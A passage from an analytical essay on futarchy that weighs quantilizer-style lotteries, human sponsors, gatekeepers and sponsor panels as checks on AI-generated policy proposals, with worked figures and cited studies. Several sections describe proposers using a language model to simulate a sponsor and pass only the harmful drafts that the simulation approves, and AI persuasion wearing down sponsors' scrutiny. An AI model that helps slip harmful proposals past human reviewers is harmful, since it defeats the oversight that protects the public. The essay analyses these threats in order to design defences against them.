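Another way to limit search is to choose at random from the better drafts instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this for AI systems in 2016 and called such a system a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a person might take by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. In a futarchy, a public body could collect the drafts people would ordinarily write, rank them by forecast P and draw one at random from the top 10%. The market would then price that draft as usual.

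The purpose is to limit harm that the score doesn't reflect. If q is 10%, each draft in the top tenth is ten times as likely to come up as it would be in a draw from the whole pool, and every other draft has no chance. No draft is more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't be more than ten times the pool's average. In general:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × average harm in the pool

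This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee.

The table applies this to the harmful loopholes, which make up one draft in 1,000 and lower V by 3 points on average.

| How the draft is chosen | Average M without loopholes | Limit on harm, as a multiple of the pool's average | Average V with loopholes |
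| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | 10 | 1.71 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.67 | 100 | 2.13 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 | −3.00 |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.85 | 10,000 | −3.00 |

Drawing from the top 10% gives up more than half of the gain in M but avoids nearly all of the harm. Drawing from the top 1% does better still in this example, but drawing from the top 0.1% yields only loopholes, so choosing the 1% cutoff would require knowing how rare loopholes are.

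The limit is a multiple of the harm already in the pool, so it is reassuring only if ordinary drafts are fairly safe. They aren't in the free-time example, where a draft from the top 10% lowers V by 0.88 points on average. The harm can also add up over many draws. And the lottery would weaken the incentive to write good proposals. With 10,000 drafts, the best one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, so a $3 million reward would have an expected value of only $3,000 for its author.

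Nobody could check that a private proposer had followed such a procedure. She could repeat the draw until she liked the result, or fill the pool with drafts that all suited her. A public body could do much better by publishing the pool, the forecasts and the method of drawing before the draw. Anyone could then confirm that the winner came from the top 10% and that the draw was random.

But an open pool is easy to flood. If there are 10,000 ordinary drafts and someone adds 1,111 that she has screened for a high forecast, hers can fill the top 10%, and one of them is then certain to win. Limiting each person to one draft would prevent this if the public body could tell people apart, but it wouldn't make the pool human-like. If every citizen used an AI system to screen 10,000 drafts and submitted the best, each draft in the pool would already be the result of an intensive search. The 1/q limit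 would then apply to the average harm of those drafts, which is about 3 points in the loophole example.

A public body could avoid this by using only texts whose age it can prove, such as bills that legislatures published before language models could write them. There are many such bills, and nobody chose them for their effect on this metric. A lottery among the better ones could be verified from start to finish, but it couldn't supply a policy for any problem that has appeared since.

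## Requiring a human sponsor

Human sponsorship requires an identified person to vouch for a proposal before the market considers it. The sponsor can judge whether the proposal would improve true welfare, V, which fees and lotteries don't require anyone to do. Traders, by contrast, make money only by forecasting the metric, M.

A factory owner who could gain equally from a tax cut or from polluting an unmonitored river would pay the same submission fee for either clause, so the fee gives him no reason to choose the less harmful one. A sponsor who lives near the river might refuse to sign the pollution clause. Most sponsors would also be embarrassed to sign a law that makes people pay each other for trivial services, and they could see what was wrong with it without any expertise.

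Sponsors should look mainly for harm to things the metric leaves out or mismeasures. A sponsor adds much less if she tries to do the traders' forecasting for them. If she refuses a school reform because she doubts that it would raise GDP, she may be blocking a good law, since traders can probably forecast that better than she can. If she refuses because the reform would leave children no time to play, she adds a judgement that market prices don't include.

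### From a signature to a petition

A government could require only a signature. That would show that a real person is willing to put their name to the proposal, but anyone with many AI-written proposals could pay people to sign them.

The government could also make the sponsor explain the proposal in public and answer questions without help. She would then have to understand every clause, including the one that lets only banks with five million prepaid accounts distribute the fuel payments. Nobody could do this for a 2,000-page bill, so the requirement would favour short proposals and exclude some useful complicated ones.

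Other versions give the sponsor something to lose if the law turns out badly. She might forfeit a deposit or lose the right to sponsor again. An elected sponsor risks her seat, though voters judge her on many things besides sponsoring one law.

In a petition, many people each vouch a little for a proposal. This measures how much support the proposal has, but its supporters may not have examined it. Crypto organisations usually count tokens instead of people. Spark runs decision markets for what it calls idea coins, and so far only Spark itself has been able to open one. Its draft rules would let anyone do so after holding 50,000 tokens for three days. Each coin could have only one open market, and the first proposal to "hit 1%", presumably of the token supply, would take the slot. One wealthy holder could therefore supply all the support a proposal needs.

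### How much discernment matters

Suppose the market would pass 100 proposals, of which 30 would lower true welfare. Careful sponsors reject 60% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 12 harmful and 63 good proposals, so 16% of the new laws are harmful instead of 30%. Sponsors who only skim might also reject 10% of the good proposals, perhaps because of an awkward title, but only 15% of the harmful ones. Then 29% of the new laws are harmful, almost the same as without sponsors.

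The general rule is easiest to write as a ratio:

harmful laws per good law = (harmful per good before) × (share of harmful accepted) / (share of good accepted)

For careful sponsors, the last two terms are 0.4/0.9, which cuts the ratio by more than half. For skimmers, they are 0.85/0.9, which barely changes it. For a sponsor who rejects 10% of all proposals at random, they are 0.9/0.9, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Requiring a signature therefore helps only to the extent that sponsors tell harmful proposals from good ones.

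If each good law raises V by 1 point and each harmful one lowers it by 2, the 100 proposals add 10 points without sponsors, 39 with careful sponsors and 12 with skimmers. But if 80 of the 100 are harmful, even careful sponsors let through 32 harmful proposals and 18 good ones, which together lower V by 46 points.

Careful reading takes time, so sponsorship also limits the number of proposals. Reading 10,000 proposals at 20 hours each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. Sponsors will be most tempted to skim when there are the most proposals to read.

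Proposers can also approach several sponsors until one agrees. If a proposer can try five careful sponsors whose judgements are independent, a harmful proposal finds a sponsor 92% of the time. Nearly every good proposal finds one too, so 28% of the new laws are harmful. Five careful sponsors then screen proposals about as well as one who skims. A public record of refusals would help, as would assigning sponsors instead of letting proposers choose them.

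### Whether sponsors read what they sign

US state legislatures offer some evidence on how sponsors behave. In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model bills, which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for legislators to introduce as their own. Journalists used an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills. At least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period were copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

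Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator, and said he was stunned to learn it. He was the primary sponsor of only one, and thirteen of the 72 became law. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that summarise a bill without giving its text or author, and Murt said he had no other way of knowing where the bills came from. After learning more about two of the bills, he said he would reconsider his support.

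A primary sponsor may not know much more. In Colorado, Jerry Sonnenberg introduced the Asbestos Transparency Act, which would have required people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to file a claim with a compensation trust before suing a company. The claim process can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Sonnenberg said he hadn't written the bill and relied on experts to explain it. He didn't know that one of them worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Colorado legislators rejected the bill twice, but 12 other states passed versions of it.

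Reporters also interviewed 44 legislators who had introduced or signed model bills, according to a companion article from the Center for Public Integrity. Most knew who had written their bill and saw no problem with copying it. A quarter couldn't recall where the idea had come from, and several hadn't realised that an interest group had written the text. One Massachusetts legislator said she and a colleague had written a bill to tax sugary drinks, but after speaking with an aide she said the American Heart Association had apparently been helping.

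The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* suggests why legislators accept ready-made bills. Many work part time with few staff, want something to show at the next election, and gain access to donors by accepting the bills. A futarchy could give its sponsors more time and staff, but they would still be tempted by a finished text that makes them look productive, and AI systems can supply such texts to anyone.

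Some legislators defended copying by arguing that outside groups have more time than they do to study a bill's effects. Uniform laws can also be useful, for example in letting doctors work in several states. Critics quoted in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reply that sponsors who borrow text overlook problems such as conflicts with their own state's laws. The investigation searched for copied text, and a sponsor can copy a bill and still understand it, so the 10,000 bills don't measure how often sponsors fail to read. The interviews are better evidence, because some sponsors couldn't say who had written their bills even though they were elected and publicly identified.

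The scientific repository arXiv uses a lighter form of sponsorship. Some new authors need an endorsement from an established one, but arXiv doesn't expect the endorser to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct. The endorser mostly confirms that the author belongs in the field, and one endorsement covers the author's later papers in that field. Since January 2026, an institutional email address has not been enough by itself. A new author also needs an earlier arXiv paper in the same field, or else a personal endorsement. This makes it harder for strangers to flood the repository, but a similar rule in a futarchy would let a proposer submit any number of AI drafts once somebody had vouched for her.

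Sponsors would probably also ask an AI system to read proposals for them. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, suggests that this would weaken their judgement. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without one missed about 3%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

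A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same bias in experts, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. However, Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer such errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The students were watching gauges under time pressure, which is very different from studying a pension reform, but the result supports requiring sponsors to defend their judgement rather than only sign.

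### Searching for what sponsors accept

A proposer can also search for drafts that a sponsor will mistakenly approve. Suppose a proposer submits the ten drafts with harmful loopholes from the earlier pool of 10,000, one after another, to a sponsor who has an independent 60% chance of catching each. The chance that she catches all ten is 0.6%. She would need a 93% chance of catching each one to have even odds of stopping them all. Limiting resubmissions would help, since a proposer with a single attempt would fail 60% of the time.

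But the proposer can also make most of these attempts in private. She could ask a language model to play the sponsor, based on the sponsor's speeches and past decisions, and submit only the drafts that the simulated sponsor accepts. If the simulation predicts the real sponsor's decision correctly four times in five, the real sponsor will reject only 27% of the harmful drafts that reach her, instead of 60%. If the 30 harmful proposals in the earlier example had all passed this screening, 26% of the new laws would be harmful instead of 16%. The sponsor would be reading as carefully as before, but more of the harmful drafts she saw would have faults she tends to miss.

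AI systems can also argue for a draft once it exists. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers they believe.

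Unlike a donor, a sponsor would have a duty to be sceptical and perhaps something to lose, and she would also have more time. But good arguments could still mislead her, even if proposers of good and bad laws used equally persuasive systems. Suppose persuasion halves every rejection rate, so that sponsors reject 30% of the harmful proposals and 5% of the good ones. The harmful share of new laws then rises from 16% to 24%, because most of the rejections that persuasion prevents were correct.

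This is a reason to have the sponsor read the text before she hears from anyone who wants it to pass, and to prefer sponsors who can consult a critic with AI tools as good as the proposer's.

### The case for a gatekeeper

Some proposals can be bad for an organisation even when every price is accurate, so distbit's post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that somebody must have the power to refuse them. Besides the undecided and deliberately vague proposals, the post describes one backed by a threat. A company that supplies trading liquidity asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The token would be worth $0.99 with the grant, but the threat lowers the reject price from $1.00 to $0.965. With a 2% adoption margin, the proposal needs an adopt price of only about $0.984, so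 it passes.

Traders are right that paying is better than suffering the sabotage. The organisation would do better still with a policy of never paying, since nobody would then gain from making threats. It can't commit to such a policy through a market that compares adopting and rejecting one proposal at a time, but a gatekeeper can do so by refusing every proposal with a threat attached.

distbit grants that traders might price in the precedent here too. If this lowered the adopt price to $0.98, the grant would fail. But the company could make a worse threat. If the reject price fell to $0.95, an adopt price of $0.98 would be more than enough.

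In another of the post's examples, a proposer offers to arrange a partnership for $300,000. The work would cost her $180,000, but the terms let her decide whether to do it. She buys tokens to hold the adopt price at $1.02, although each would be worth only $0.99 if she didn't deliver. If traders sell her 4 million tokens, she can skip the work and overpay by $120,000, which is cheaper than doing it. If they sell her 10 million, skipping the work would mean overpaying by $300,000, so she does it and the tokens are worth what she paid. A court can't make her do the work when the contract lets her choose, but a reviewer could insist on a contract that requires it.

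distbit proposes some remedies that need no reviewer, such as letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, or making some decisions at random. But distbit knows of no defence other than permissioned review that could deal with all of the attacks, and concedes that it has a serious cost. Reviewers can let their own malicious proposals through and block any proposal to stop them. The organisation then has to trust the reviewers, which is the kind of dependence that people often adopt futarchy to avoid.

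MetaDAO has a version of this problem. According to its disclosure in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, the keyholders who can remove or cancel proposals act under the direction of Organization Technology, the company that develops MetaDAO's software. The company receives up to $240,000 a month under a contract the markets approved. A successful proposal could transfer this control to someone else. But the people able to cancel such a proposal, or one to cut the company's budget, would be among those with the most to lose if it passed.

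There is little evidence that traders can defend these markets from attack. Galaxy reports that one early MetaDAO proposal failed even though someone allegedly spent a quarter of a million dollars trying to push it through. Galaxy has a financial interest in MetaDAO, since it makes markets in MetaDAO's token and can borrow up to 600,000 tokens to do so. Traders beat that attack by selling into it, which wouldn't help against a threat that makes the high adopt price correct.

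Gatekeepers can also block good proposals that they dislike. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* mentions that MetaDAO's markets approved a token burn, the permanent destruction of some of the organisation's tokens, against its team's wishes. If every proposal had needed the team's signature, traders would never have priced the burn.

### Lower margins for team proposals

An organisation can make proposals without a sponsor harder to pass instead of blocking them. MetaDAO appears to do this, since Solana Compass reports two margins that give team proposals a six-percentage-point advantage over outside ones.

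Other accounts are less specific. Bankless gives a single margin of 3%, and MetaDAO's own disclosure doesn't mention margins. According to Alea Research, the required price difference is one of several settings that are mostly specific to each proposal and up to the organisation's team members. If so, a team could favour its own proposals even without a formal rule, by choosing the margins for proposals after reading them.

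How far a sponsor should lower the margin depends on her record. Suppose good and worthless proposals change M by 3 and −0.5 points, with the same price noise as in the earlier example. Passing a proposal is then worthwhile if it has more than a one in seven chance of being good. If prices reflect only what traders make of the text and ignore who sponsors it, the best margin is:

| Share of the sponsor's proposals that are good | Best margin (points of M) |
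| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 78% | 0 |
| 98% | −1 |

A negative margin makes sense only for a sponsor who is right nearly four times in five before the market has set a price. Some teams may be right that often, and a lenient margin also stops price noise from blocking routine business. But if traders already know the sponsor's record, they will raise the adopt price, and lowering the margin as well would count her record twice.

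These margins concern M, where traders have the advantage. If a sponsor is good at spotting harm to V, her objections would be more useful as a reason to raise the margin. If she objected that a law would use up people's free time, the law might need a P of 5 instead of 2. This wouldn't stop a proposal that exploits a huge loophole, but no single person could block a proposal.

### Liable, random and rival sponsors

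A sponsor has a reason to read proposals carefully if she can lose money on harmful ones. Suppose she earns $10,000 for each proposal she signs and pays a penalty for each that turns out to be harmful. If 30% of proposals are harmful, she profits from signing them unread as long as the penalty is below about $33,000. If she reads carefully, only 16% of those she signs are harmful, so she can make money with a penalty of up to $62,500. A penalty between these figures makes signing profitable only for careful sponsors. At $50,000, a careful sponsor earns an average of $1,500 for each proposal she examines, enough to pay for 30 hours of reading at $50 an hour. A penalty above $62,500 would drive careful sponsors away too.

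This works only if someone can later establish that a law was harmful. If the test is whether M fell, the sponsor is just betting on the metric again and has no reason to protect the river that nobody monitors. A later vote or jury could judge V more directly, but the verdict might take years and might blame her for bad luck. If only half of all harms were discovered, the penalty would have to double to deter her equally. A proposer with $9 million to gain could also promise to cover a $50,000 penalty. It would be harder to compensate a sponsor for losing her reputation or the right to sponsor again.

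Random selection stops a proposer from choosing a lenient sponsor, or bribing one in advance, as long as nobody knows who the sponsor will be. *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles* proposes something similar for organisations that fund physical sites. Randomly assigned inspectors visit each site and assess how much money it can use effectively, and the median assessment caps the grant. If the median is $12,000, token holders can't vote to give the site more. In a futarchy, a random panel could likewise cap what a proposal pays its proposer without having to judge the whole policy.

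The number of sponsors who must agree affects both accuracy and the danger that distbit describes. The table uses the same 30 harmful and 70 good proposals. Each sponsor independently rejects 60% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the good ones. The last two columns show how many dishonest sponsors it takes to guarantee that a harmful proposal gets in or a good one stays out.

| Whose approval is needed | Harmful let through | Good let through | Share harmful | Needed to admit | Needed to block |
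| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of five | 28 | 70 | 28% | 1 | 5 |
| One assigned sponsor | 12 | 63 | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Three of five | 10 | 69 | 12% | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 0.3 | 41 | 1% | 5 | 1 |

A majority vote of five sponsors lets through fewer harmful proposals and more good ones than a single sponsor does. It is also harder to corrupt. If a fifth of potential sponsors are dishonest, a single random sponsor is dishonest 20% of the time, but a random panel of five has a dishonest majority only about 6% of the time. Requiring all five to agree excludes nearly all harmful proposals, but it lets any one of them block any proposal.

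The panel's advantage depends on its members judging independently. If one well-written AI argument persuades all five members, or they all use the same AI system to summarise the text, five sponsors are little better than one. Citizens chosen at random may also know nothing about the subject.

Rival sponsors are harder to persuade because they have their own reasons to look for faults. If a bank with only two million prepaid accounts had to countersign the fuel plan, it would soon find the clause that shuts it out. But it might also refuse a good plan that would lose it customers, or demand a clause in its favour in return for signing. Two parties who meet often could agree to sign each other's proposals. If they did, 30% of the laws would be harmful again.

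It may be safer to let rivals argue against a proposal without letting them block it. A rival could write the case against it, and a randomly chosen panel could read both that and the sponsor's case before deciding. The rival would contribute expertise, and the panel would have no stake in the outcome. If both sides used AI systems of similar skill, their persuasiveness might partly cancel out. But a rival objects only to what hurts her. If two banks would both profit from hidden card fees, neither would object to them, and neither has much reason to speak for people not yet born.
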